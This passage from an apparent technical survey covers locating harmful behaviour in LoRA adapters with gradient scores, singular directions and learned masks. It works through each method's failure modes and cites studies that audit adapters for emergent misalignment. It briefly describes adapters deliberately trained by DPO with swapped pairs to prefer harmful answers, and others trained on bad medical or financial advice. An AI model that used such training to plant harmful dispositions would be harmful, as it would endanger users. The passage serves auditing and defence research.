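$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 100\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0 & -100\\0 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

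and deleting either of these would leave a huge entry that the other one had been cancelling.

Kim tested the simplest case, rescaling without mixing, on six trained adapters for small text classifiers. Three had rank 16 and classified the sentiment of film reviews, and three had rank 8 and detected paraphrases. Each had about 300 or 400 rank components. Rescaling didn't change the adapters' predictions, but of the twelve components with the largest gradients, typically only five remained in the top twelve for the sentiment adapters and four for the paraphrase adapters. Giving each column of $B$ the same length as its matching row of $A$ before scoring restored full agreement. Rescaling doesn't affect gradient times weight. Neither method helps once $M$ mixes the components.

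In those adapters, the change in ranking had little effect on accuracy. Kim deleted the top quarter of components as ranked before rescaling and as ranked after it. The two selections differed a lot, but the resulting accuracies typically differed by only about 1 percentage point on sentiment and 0.25 on paraphrases. Deleting different components can evidently do similar damage. This is reassuring for compressing an adapter but a problem for localisation, where the list of components is the result.

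The components stored in a trained adapter are not necessarily the natural ones to score, even if nobody rotates them. Common optimisers such as AdamW adjust each entry separately, so training does treat the stored components differently from rotated ones, but this doesn't guarantee that each component has a distinct role. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) argues that ranking components is meaningful only if training breaks the symmetry between equivalent factors, and proposes a training method that does so. Adding that method's components in order of their learned relevance recovered most of $\Delta W$ much sooner than adding them in random order. Ordinary LoRA training has no such mechanism. Compressing an adapter, or extracting it again from merged weights, also gives it new factors.

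### Scores that do not depend on the factors

Factoring $\Delta W$ differently leaves $W$, and therefore $G$, unchanged, so it doesn't change any score computed only from $G$ and $\Delta W$. In the example, the four entries of $\Delta W$ score 1, 0, 0 and −1 before and after the rotation. The rows score 1 and −1, and the whole matrix scores 0. A layer's score is the sum over its matrices, so it doesn't change either. Integrated gradients for these units also stay the same, because the path from adapter off to adapter on depends only on $\Delta W$.

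Scoring every entry of $\Delta W$ requires the full matrix $G$, which can be expensive to store. Rows are cheaper, because their scores follow from the ordinary gradients of $B$:

$$\sum_j G_{ij}\,\Delta W_{ij} = \sum_k B_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial B_{ik}}.$$

Adding up gradient times weight along a row of $B$ therefore gives the score of the same row of $\Delta W$, even though the individual terms depend on how $\Delta W$ is factored. Adding down a column of $A$ likewise gives the score of the same column of $\Delta W$. This works only with signed scores, since a sum of absolute values would change with $M$.

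Rows are also easy to ablate. For any factorisation $\Delta W = BA$, setting a row of $B$ to zero sets the same row of $\Delta W$ to zero. Setting a single entry of $\Delta W$ to zero usually raises the rank, so the result may no longer fit into an adapter of the same size.

Atkinson and colleagues scored rows in their study of self-reports. The meaning of a row depends on the matrix. In the matrices that feed the hidden neurons of an MLP (the part of each layer that processes every token separately), each row corresponds to one neuron. In the matrices that write to the residual stream (the running vector that every layer reads and adds to), each row corresponds to one coordinate of that vector, and a behaviour may well be spread over many coordinates.

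For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with a rank-16 adapter, the options compare as follows when the score is signed gradient times weight:

| Unit | Number per matrix | Same after rescaling | Same after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry of $B$ or $A$ | 131,072 | yes | no |
| Rank component | 16 | yes | no |
| Entry of $\Delta W$ | 16,777,216 | yes | yes |
| Row of $\Delta W$ | 4,096 | yes | yes |
| Singular direction of $\Delta W$ | 16 | yes | yes, if the singular values differ |
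| Whole matrix | 1 | yes | yes |

Opposite effects cancel inside larger units. The matrix in the example scores 0 although it contains one entry that raises $f$ by 1 and another that lowers it by 1. When a matrix scores near zero, it makes sense to score its rows or singular directions too before dismissing it.

Absolute gradients are also unreliable for scoring whole matrices, because the base model's weights can be rescaled without changing its output too. An attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, compares a query with a key, and only their product matters. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves the output unchanged, but it halves the query gradients and doubles the key gradients. Kim applied such rescalings throughout a sentiment classifier, then removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from both the original and the rescaled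 model. The two models made identical predictions before pruning, but afterwards the original had 50.92% accuracy, about chance, and the rescaled one had 94.84%. Those rescalings were much stronger than the imbalances Kim found in public models, but some model compression methods deliberately rescale weights in this way.

Kim also proposes a sensitivity score for a whole adapter matrix that is the same for every pair of factors:

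$$\left\| \Pi_B G + G\,\Pi_A - \Pi_B G\,\Pi_A \right\|_F.$$

Here $\Pi_B$ and $\Pi_A$ are the projections onto the column space of $B$ and the row space of $A$, and the bars denote the Frobenius norm. The expression keeps only the part of $G$ along which $\Delta W$ can change, to first order, without exceeding rank $r$. *LoRA-Muon* (2026), which uses the same projections to design an optimiser, proves that they don't depend on the choice of $B$ and $A$ for a given $\Delta W$. The score has no sign, and like any gradient norm it measures the response to a small change rather than the effect of deletion.

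### Singular directions

Anyone who wants a short list of parts for each matrix can use the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It writes the update as

$$\Delta W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top,$$

where the output directions $u_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the input directions $v_k$ are too, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ are non-negative and sorted from largest to smallest. This looks like a sum of rank components, but it depends only on $\Delta W$. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $\sigma_k$ is $u_k^\top G v_k$, so gradient times weight gives each direction the score $\sigma_k u_k^\top G v_k$. These scores add up to $\langle G, \Delta W\rangle$, the score of the whole matrix.

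In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) compute the decomposition without forming $\Delta W$. They use the QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular unit vectors and a small triangular matrix. This gives $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$. The SVD of the $r \times r$ matrix $R_B R_A^\top$ then has the same singular values as $BA$, and multiplying its directions by $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ gives those of $BA$. This took 0.78 milliseconds per matrix, compared with 73 milliseconds for the direct method. The gradients need no extra backward pass. Since $u_k$ is a combination of the columns of $B$, written $u_k = Bc_k$, the gradient for $\sigma_k$ equals $c_k^\top (\partial f/\partial A)\, v_k / s$.

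The singular value decomposition (SVD) is unique, apart from signs, only when the singular values differ. In the example, both equal 1, so the original and rotated components are both valid SVDs. One gives scores of +1 and −1 and the other gives two zeros, so the SVD doesn't determine the scores in the example that motivated its use.

Singular values that are close but not equal cause nearly as much trouble. Suppose the update has diagonal entries 1.01 and −0.99 and zeros elsewhere. With the same $G$, its singular directions score 1.01 and −0.99. If the two zeros change to 0.01 and −0.01, as they could after a few more training steps, the singular directions rotate by 22.5 degrees and their scores become 0.72 and −0.70, although no entry has moved by more than 0.01. If the diagonal entries were 1.5 and −0.5 instead, the same change would alter the scores by less than 0.001. In the first case,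 the two scores sum to 0.02 both before and after the change, so it is sensible to score directions with similar singular values as one group.

Even when the singular directions are unique, they needn't correspond to behaviours. The SVD makes them perpendicular, but nothing in training requires a harmful disposition and a writing style to lie on perpendicular directions. If the two overlap, each singular direction may contain some of both.

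### How concentrated trained adapters are

Localisation would be easier if a few directions in the LoRA update caused most of the harmful behaviour. Measured by size, a few directions often make up most of the update. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping report in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* that LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than their nominal rank. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. With one singular value of 10 and fifteen of 1, it is only 1.15, although the rank is 16. The optimiser also affects how concentrated the update is. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) reports highly concentrated update steps when training GPT-2 Small with AdamW at rank 128, and proposes an optimiser that spreads the steps across more directions.

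A large singular value means that a direction changed a lot, but not necessarily that the behaviour depends on it. *LoRA-Lens* compared the two for attention's query matrix and its value matrix, which determines what information a head passes on. It measured the share of an adapter's rank that carries a meaningful part of the update's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). Training reduced this share from 1.0 to between 0.43 and 0.83 across five models, and the reduction was two to three times larger in the value adapters than in the query adapters. The value adapters' $B$ matrices nevertheless had Fisher values about 30 to 350 times higher than those of the query adapters, even though their energy suggests that they have more rank to spare.

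Part of that ratio could come from the choice of factors, since the gradient of $B$ is proportional to the size of $A$, and an $A$ ten times larger would by itself give Fisher values a hundred times higher. The study's rank experiments are stronger evidence. Reducing the rank of the query adapters was safe in the tested models, but reducing the rank of the value adapters could hurt performance. Cutting the query adapters while keeping the value adapters intact lowered performance by at most 0.006, compared with up to 0.067 when the cuts were chosen by energy. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when repairing models with deliberately corrupted MLP layers, where an adapter on the value matrix recovered much more than one on the query or key matrix.

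Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, measured concentration by behaviour, using two models of 3 billion parameters and reasoning tasks such as school maths. Their method, learned-basis LoRA, first trains an ordinary adapter for a while. It then finds a set of perpendicular unit vectors $U$ that spans the columns of each $B$, rewrites $B$ as $UC$, freezes $U$ and continues training $C$ and $A$. The conversion changes only how $B$ is factored, and it left accuracy the same in 14 conversions.

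They first checked whether the useful part of a fully trained adapter lies within the learned directions. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61% with its full adapter and 32% without it. It scored 53% with only the part of $B$ inside the learned directions, 29% with only the part outside them, and 31% with only the part inside random directions. The random control is weak because those directions contained only 0.6% of the energy of $B$, compared with 96% for the learned ones, so using them deleted almost the entire update and was bound to remove its effect.

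Their ablations of single directions are more informative. Removing one direction in a query matrix of the Qwen model lowered maths accuracy by 14 points, about half of what the adapter had added. They also ranked all the directions by such ablations and kept only the top 32. This gave 55%, compared with 32% for 32 random directions. The effect was much less concentrated in the Llama model. Removing its most important direction for maths lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, or two questions in 256, and noise could easily produce a difference that small in the largest of many effects.

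Sato and colleagues also found that the most important directions lay in late layers, in the query, attention-output and MLP-output matrices, but they had put adapters only there. When they repeated their tests with rotated directions, the results were mixed, and they concluded that the sparse effect is real but no particular set of directions is privileged. We would expect no set to be privileged, because the factors are not unique and the vectors in $U$ can also be rotated without changing the space they span.

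Several directions can contribute to an adapter's effect even when their contributions are unequal. *ReGRA* (2026), which trains a second adapter on top of a first, tested the second adapter's eight singular components separately. On a set of programming problems, seven components each raised the success rate by 0.79 to 1.85 points, and all eight together raised it by 2.65. The seven separate gains add up to more than 5.5 points, so the components must partly duplicate each other.

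#### Editing singular values with gradients

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, come closest to testing gradient scores on singular directions. They trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on maths, code, instruction following and commonsense questions. They computed $u_k^\top G v_k$ on 128 examples for the attention-output and MLP-output matrices, and used it to adjust about a thousand singular values without changing the directions. One version ranked directions by the absolute score, then amplified the highest-ranked and weakened the lowest-ranked. A control applied the same factors to randomly chosen directions.

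The ranking did no better than chance. Across the eight combinations of model and task, it beat the random control twice, tied twice and lost four times. This may be because the score, like any absolute gradient, ignores the sign, so it can amplify directions that are already too strong.

Another version used the gradient's sign, raising the singular values whose increase would lower the loss. It produced both the best and the worst single results. Llama's accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 74.0% to 78.4%, compared with 74.3% for the random control, but Qwen's score on a strict test of instruction following fell from 59.0% to 17.3%, compared with 59.7% for random changes. Without a rule that kept the sum of the singular values constant, Qwen's score fell to 1.7%. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the loss on the calibration examples and what the test measures.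 A similar mismatch could arise with harmful behaviour if the behaviour metric captures only part of it.

#### Layers and types of matrix

Studies that remove larger parts of an adapter also find unequal contributions. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) examined an adapter for a text-based household game, measuring how often the model won and how often it followed a particular rule. The full adapter scored 0.90 on both measures, and the MLP part alone scored 0.92 on both. The attention part alone scored 0.77 for winning but 0.07 for following the rule, and the middle layers alone scored 0.83 and 0.52. With 60 games, small differences could be noise, but the fall from 0.90 to 0.07 is much too large for that. Two behaviours from the same adapter can therefore depend on different parts of it, so scores have to be computed separately for each behaviour.

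*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) also found the MLP parts more important. Removing all the attention adapters from a reasoning model still left it better than the base model, but removing all the MLP adapters damaged it severely. Another advantage of rank-1 adapters is that each matrix has one component and $M$ is a single number, so changing the factors can only rescale them.

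Almost all of this evidence on concentration comes from harmless tasks. A habit of giving harmful advice across many subjects could be spread more widely through the adapter than skill at school maths, or it could depend on a single direction that has the same effect in every subject. An auditor who keeps only an adapter's largest singular directions to make it easier to examine is assuming that the harmful behaviour depends on those directions.

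### Reading the weights alone

Singular values and directions can be computed without running the model, and evidence suggests that they reveal what an adapter was trained to do. Han and colleagues trained classifiers on thousands of image-generation adapters to recognise attributes of the people in each adapter's training photographs. A simple classifier given the raw entries of $B$ and $A$ had an AUC of 0.52. The AUC is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Their own classifier reached 0.90 when given singular directions, but scored close to the simpler classifiers when given the raw factors instead.

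Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, applied the idea to harmful adapters. Paul trained 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the query and value matrices of every layer. Ten came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Most of the others came from DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Paul swapped the answers in each pair so that the model learned to prefer the harmful or unhelpful one. For each matrix, Paul recorded the size of $\Delta W$, the spread of its singular values, and how closely its singular directions matched those of an average healthy adapter.

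A classifier trained on these features correctly labelled all 11 test adapters as healthy or altered. Paul then asked the models 330 harmful questions. Models trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score and the compliance rate had a rank correlation of 0.72.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds. The healthy adapters all scored about 0.001 and the DPO adapters about 0.999, so it mostly reflects the difference between two groups. The adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored near 0.999, although they complied with only 15.3% of the harmful questions. The groups differ in training method as well as in harm, and the classifier could be detecting DPO. Its results on adapters that Paul built directly from activations, without gradient training, fit this explanation: it rated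 every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter. (Those adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so they say little about working attacks.)

Among the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, the size of $\Delta W$ had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. Longer training also raised compliance, with a correlation of 0.986, so size may simply reflect the amount of training.

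Reading the weights requires no prompts or behaviour metric, which suits screening a large public repository, but it needs labelled adapters of the right kind to learn from. Like the backdoor classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, it gives only one result per adapter. Paul did compare matrices, and could partly distinguish harmful from unhelpful training using the value matrices alone (AUC 0.83), but not using the query matrices (0.50). With only five test adapters, the confidence intervals were 0.25 to 1 and 0 to 1, respectively. Even a clear difference would show only where training left a recognisable trace.

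Interpreting individual directions is also risky without a comparison. *From LoRA to Language* checked which tokens the top singular directions of three game-playing adapters would promote. Most of the game's command words were the top token for some direction in some layer, but this was true of all three adapters, so a match was not specific to any one of them.

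## The assumptions behind gradient scores and how they fail

Backpropagation computes gradients exactly. Errors arise when someone uses a gradient to predict what removing part of an adapter would do, or to claim that this part causes the harm. These inferences depend on six assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

### Local linearity

Gradient times weight assumes that the behaviour metric $f$ keeps changing at the same rate all the way down to zero. Suppose instead that $f$ depends on the adapter's strength $t$ through a logistic curve,

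$$f(t) = \sigma(6t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

At full strength, $t = 1$, the curve is almost flat. Its slope is about 0.015, so gradient times weight predicts that switching the adapter off will lower $f$ by about 0.015. In fact $f$ falls by about 0.50, more than thirty times as much. This flattening is called saturation. It is most likely where a harmful behaviour is strongest, because small changes barely affect the output of a model that already assigns nearly all its probability to one answer.

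Some of the saturation comes from the choice of metric. The log-odds of $\sigma(6t)$ are $6t$, which is linear in $t$. This is one reason to use differences in log-probability rather than probabilities. Changing the metric doesn't help with saturation inside the network.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a correction that adds the curvature of $f$. If $\delta$ is the change and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

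$$\nabla f \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta.$$

The second term takes only one extra backward pass, and splitting the change into several smaller steps makes the estimate more accurate. For the logistic curve, the options compare as follows:

| Estimate of the fall in $f$ | Value | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at full strength | 0.015 | 1 |
| Gradient with the adapter off | 1.500 | 1 |
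| Gradient and curvature at full strength | 0.059 | 2 |
| Gradient and curvature in five steps | 0.488 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients, three midpoints | 0.497 | 3 |
| True value | 0.498 | |

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature to compute a reliability score, which is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate. They treat estimates with a score above 0.3 as suspect, and the example has a score of about 3.

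They tested this on activations rather than weights, in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They swapped the activations of attention heads and other parts between two prompts and compared the true effects with the gradient estimates. For the five parts with the largest effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and task. Most of the error came from the layers after the swapped part. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the part itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so checking whether the part itself behaves linearly isn't enough.

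The single-step correction reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task and roughly doubled it in the other. With five steps, the error for GPT-2 on a name-identification task fell from 18% to 3%, about the same as with integrated gradients. But on factual recall no method got the error below 32%. In one model, the warning score flagged 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were badly wrong.

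*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient scores for parameters directly. It copied weights from instruction-tuned Llama models into their base models, one attention head or MLP neuron at a time, and compared the measured effects with a gradient estimate, which is the gradient at the base model times the change in the weights. The two methods' top 20 heads overlapped by 66–68% at every model size. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap was 80% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 53% at 8 billion and 49% at 13 billion. Chance would give less than 1%, so the gradient is a useful filter, but in the largest model it missed about half of the top 1,000 neurons. Measuring every neuron in that model directly took 20 days, while the gradient estimate took 28 seconds. A reasonable compromise is to score everything with gradients and then measure the top few hundred candidates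 directly.

### Additivity

Ranking parameters and removing the top ones assumes that their separate effects add up. This assumption fails in the logistic example if two rank components with strengths $a$ and $b$ share the push, so that $f = \sigma(3a + 3b)$. Deleting either component lowers $f$ by 0.045, but deleting both lowers it by 0.498, more than five times the sum of the separate effects.

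Better gradients can't fix this, because 0.045 is already the exact effect of deleting each component alone. Integrated gradients give each component a score of 0.249, which is more than five times that effect, although the scores add up to the correct total.

Attention layers produce the same pattern when two tokens carry the same information, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes. If one token's attention score drops, the softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to 1, shifts the weight to the other token, so the output changes only when both scores drop. More generally, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows that the effect of intervening on one pathway can depend on another pathway into the same part of the network.

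Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that interactions between neurons were stronger in earlier layers. On a task that required answers in capital letters, removing a fairly small set of early neurons made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. The effects of later neurons were closer to additive, so there is more reason to doubt summed scores for early layers.

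Second derivatives can measure interactions between pairs of components. The leading interaction between components $i$ and $j$ is $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$. The adapter with 3,584 rank components has about 6.4 million pairs, and measuring them all would still miss interactions among three or more components. It is usually more practical to ablate a chosen set of components together and report the measured effect instead of the sum of their scores.

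### The reference state

A removal score also depends on what replaces the removed part and on the state of the other components. Removing part of an adapter's $\Delta W$ restores the pretrained values, but the state of the other components has to be chosen. In the two-component example, adding one component to the base model raises $f$ by 0.453, while removing one from the full model lowers $f$ by only 0.045. The first change measures how close the component is to being sufficient, and a gradient at the base model estimates it. The second measures how necessary the component is, and a gradient at the full model estimates it.

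The choice of reference can change conclusions about methods as well as parameters. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding the parts of a network that perform a task, notes that switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods.

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested gradient scores on a Gemma-2b text classifier tuned with LoRA, though they scored input tokens rather than parameters. A second model rewrote the highest-scoring tokens until the classification flipped or half of the text had been rewritten. On short film reviews, integrated gradients did no better than random ranking. The second model rewrote about 45% of the tokens with either one, compared with about 33% when tokens were ranked by the size of the gradient. This may be because the reference for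 integrated gradients was a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word, but using only five steps along the path may also have contributed.

The adapter-off model is a better reference because it is a working language model, whereas a model with a partly deleted adapter may not be. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used the probability a model assigned to altered inputs to check whether they still resembled normal text for that model. A similar check would reveal general damage from a partial deletion, since a damaged model assigns unusually low probabilities to ordinary text.

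An adapter trained on good advice could also serve as a reference for one trained on bad advice. Comparing the two would cancel out much of what both learned about the subject and the answer format. The adapters should start from the same random $A$ and see their examples in the same order. Otherwise, much of the difference between them would be due to chance.

### The metric

Most metrics use the log-probabilities of fixed answers, but harm occurs in text that the model writes freely, so the size of a change in the metric may not match the change in harm. If a harmful answer's log-probability rises from −60 to −50, the metric changes by 10, although the model will still practically never write that answer. By contrast, if the probability of a harmful answer's first word rises from 10% to 40%, the metric changes by only about 1.4, but the harm becomes much more frequent. An average over many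 prompts can therefore consist mostly of changes that no user would ever see.

This is why Sun, Zhang and colleagues avoided token probabilities in their study of instruction following. They averaged the difference in activations between prompts with and without an instruction, and used the resulting direction to measure whether the model had registered the instruction. They first checked that adding this direction to the base model's activations made the model follow the instruction. This worked for six types of instruction, and they dropped the others because the directions were too weak. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies how an irrelevant number in the prompt biases a model's estimates, also confirmed that its metric tracked the bias before using the metric for attribution.

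For a harmful adapter, the check requires no new training. One can run the adapter at several strengths, or use several checkpoints from training, and compute both the metric and the share of harmful answers in freely written text. If the two don't rise and fall together, the gradient of the metric describes something other than the harm. Such a mismatch can be serious: when Tian and colleagues adjusted singular values to reduce the loss, the instruction-following score collapsed.

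A metric that passes this test may still fail after an ablation, because the ablated model is a new model. The final evaluation should therefore use the ablated model's written answers, whatever metric produced the scores.

### The prompts

Gradient scores describe the behaviour on the prompts used to compute them. In Zuo, Huang and Wang's *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), adapters trained on four datasets each had a different list of the seven most important layers out of 24. Two lists typically shared about four layers, compared with two by chance, and only the first three layers appeared in all four.

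Sun, Zhang and colleagues found something similar for types of instruction. They selected 2,000 early neurons for each type and copied those neurons' tuned weights into the base model. The model usually improved most on the type used to select the neurons, with partial gains on the others.

A ranking can also change because the sample is small. Zuo and colleagues repeatedly chose layers for a 3-billion-parameter model, using new prompts each time. The overlap between selections (shared layers divided by all layers selected) was 0.52 with 10 prompts, 0.65 with 30 and 0.69 with 100. A single parameter's score probably needs more prompts than a layer's, because a layer's score averages over many parameters.

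For emergent misalignment, the prompts need to cover subjects outside the training data, because the goal is to explain the broad harm. Scoring two separate sets of subjects and comparing the rankings shows whether the same parameters matter in both. It also helps to keep a third set out of the scoring.

### Changed parameters and where the effect appears

Changing one matrix can affect behaviour mostly through parts of the network that didn't change. Zuo and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B on only the query, key and value matrices of attention. They then intervened on the output of one attention or MLP block at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's top token changed. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total change and attention blocks for 41.6%, although training had not changed any MLP weights. This happens because the altered attention output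 enters the residual stream, and later MLP blocks take this as input and transform it.

However, MLP blocks contribute heavily to the output of any language model, so disturbing them matters with or without an adapter. Zuo and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they replaced one block's output with the output recorded when the adapter was off. The MLP share was 62.4–63.8% across three datasets, but it was 56.2–60.0% without LoRA, so the adapter accounts for a difference of only about 4 to 6 percentage points. The experiment shows that the effects of an attention adapter pass through MLP blocks, but the 58.4% figure does not measure how much of the adapter's effect does so.

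Switching off the adapter on one type of attention matrix at a time showed that the value matrices accounted for about 46% of the effect and the query and key matrices for about 27% each. An auditor can use these shares to decide which adapter parameters to remove, but can't use the share for MLP blocks this way because those blocks have no adapter parameters.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison in models where training had changed all the weights. Swapping activations pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while swapping weights pointed more towards MLP neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. The early neurons were more necessary for performance and closer to sufficient. The researchers conclude that the heads collect and pass on a signal that the early neurons produce.

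Gradients with respect to adapter parameters distinguish the layer that changed from later layers where the effect appears, because backpropagation passes through the later blocks and attributes the effect to the parameter that changed. People can confuse these layers when they combine different kinds of evidence, for example by deleting the adapter in layer 15 because an activation study pointed to that layer. Even a correct location may not be the best place for a repair. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), which repairs errors in code-generating models, concludes that the highest-scoring neurons are not by themselves suitable places for the fix.

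### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Integrated gradients fix saturation and give scores that sum to the right total. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this total doesn't guarantee anything about individual scores. Their theorem concerns methods that give each feature $j$ of an example $x$ a score $\Phi_j$, relative to a baseline distribution $\mu$. It covers every method with two properties:

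- The method is complete, meaning that the scores always sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$.
- The method is linear, meaning that if $f$ is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients have both properties. For an adapter, the features can be the strengths of its rank components, which are all 1 in the example and all 0 in the baseline.

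Let $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$ be two descriptions of how the output might vary while one feature $j$ stays within a radius $\delta > 0$ of its current value and the other features stay fixed. For example, the output might rise under one and fall under the other. A test uses only the scores to choose between them, possibly with some randomness. Its specificity is its lowest probability of choosing $g^{(0)}$ among all the models for which $g^{(0)}$ is correct. Its sensitivity is defined in the same way for $g^{(1)}$.

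The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to take values beyond the interval, and the baseline must put some probability there. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include every function that follows either description inside the interval and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. Then every test based on a complete and linear method satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

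A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality, so no such test is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof works by changing the model far from the example, which can give the feature any score without affecting what happens nearby. The two-component adapter shows the idea. The functions $\sigma(3a+3b)$ and $0.249a + 0.249b$ have the same integrated gradients, 0.249 for each component. But deleting one component lowers the first function by 0.045 and the second by 0.249, and nothing in the scores distinguishes them. (With the adapter-off baseline, the theorem strictly covers weakening a component by, say, 90% but not deleting it completely, because the baseline has to lie outside the interval. The example shows that the problem extends to deletion.)

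The theorem concerns the worst case in a rich class of models. It doesn't show that integrated gradients are wrong for any particular adapter, and trained networks may be better behaved than the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images, then tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising an input feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients did better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. These tests covered input features, so they suggest a risk for adapter parameters but don't measure it.

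Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that plain gradients correctly detect sensitivity to small enough changes. Running the model many times with altered features can answer the question as accurately as needed if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Additional knowledge about the model can also help, as can a method that optimises directly for the question.

### Learning which parts to keep

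Matryoshka Attribution, the method Arora and colleagues propose, takes the last of these approaches. It learns a ranking such that keeping only the top parts, for any number of them, preserves the behaviour as well as possible. Each part $i$ has a score $s_i$, initially zero. Every training step draws a random budget $k$ and computes the mask

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k,$$

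where the second equation determines the constant $c_k$. A part with $\alpha_i = 1$ stays as it is, one with $\alpha_i = 0$ goes to its reference state, and values in between mix the two. The method runs the partly masked model, computes a loss and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. Increasing $k$ raises every $\alpha_i$, so the selections for different budgets fit inside each other like Russian dolls, which explains the name. Since the other parts are usually partly masked as well, training takes interactions into account.

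Arora and colleagues prove that the first step is closely related to integrated gradients. With $N$ parts, learning rate $\eta$ and plain gradient descent, the expected scores after one step are

$$-\frac{\eta}{6}\left(\mathrm{IG}_i - \frac1N \sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j\right) + O(1/N),$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the integrated gradient of the loss with each point $t$ on the path weighted by $6t(1-t)$. These are integrated gradients with the average subtracted and extra weight on the middle of the path. A different distribution of budgets gives the ordinary, evenly weighted version. The learned scores move away from integrated gradients only in later steps, when the masks start to differ between parts.

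The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the learned scores, because they are neither complete nor linear. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the masks unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. This doesn't guarantee a good ranking, because training can still settle on a poor one, and the ranking's quality is limited by the loss and the prompts. The method also needs hundreds or thousands of training steps for each behaviour.

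The method works well in practice. It leads the public ranking on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well selected parts of a network reproduce the full model's answers on tasks such as arithmetic. Its average score is 5.6, and the runner-up's is 1.95. That margin somewhat overstates the difference, because a selection scores higher if it favours the right answer even more strongly than the full model does, and because large selections dominate the score. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that emphasises small selections. On this measure, their standard version was better than integrated gradients for some types of network part and slightly worse for others, although a version trained with more small budgets did better than integrated gradients.

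#### From activations to weights

The benchmark concerns activations, but the same masks work for the difference between two checkpoints $\theta_b$ and $\theta_s$:

$$\theta^* = \theta_b + \alpha \odot (\theta_s - \theta_b).$$

For an adapter, $\theta_b$ is the frozen model and the difference is $\Delta W$. The loss can come from ratings of sampled text. In Arora and colleagues' refusal experiment, the learned mask preserved other abilities much better than Expected Gradients did. The instruction-following score was 71.7 with the learned mask and 47.5 with Expected Gradients.

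They also applied the method to emergent misalignment. They trained LoRA adapters on bad medical or financial advice, and on harmless habits that can spread the same way, such as answering French questions in German or writing like a pirate. They then learned scores for the rows of $\Delta W$, using the training loss as the objective, and tested the selected rows on prompts like those used in training and on other kinds.

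Keeping about 0.1% of the update recovered nearly all of the improvement in loss on held-out examples. Keeping less than 1% restored the trained behaviour on prompts like those in training, but restoring its spread to other prompts usually took more. In some cases, keeping less than 0.1% preserved the trained behaviour and almost eliminated the spread. In other cases, including medical advice in Qwen2.5-14B, the behaviour and its spread appeared together as more rows were restored.

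An auditor who scored such an adapter only on medical questions could therefore find a tiny set of parameters that reproduces the bad medical advice but not the broad misalignment. This result would not show that the broad misalignment needs many parameters, because the training loss did not measure behaviour on other prompts. Training a mask on those prompts might yield an equally small set.

#### Interference in a low-rank matrix

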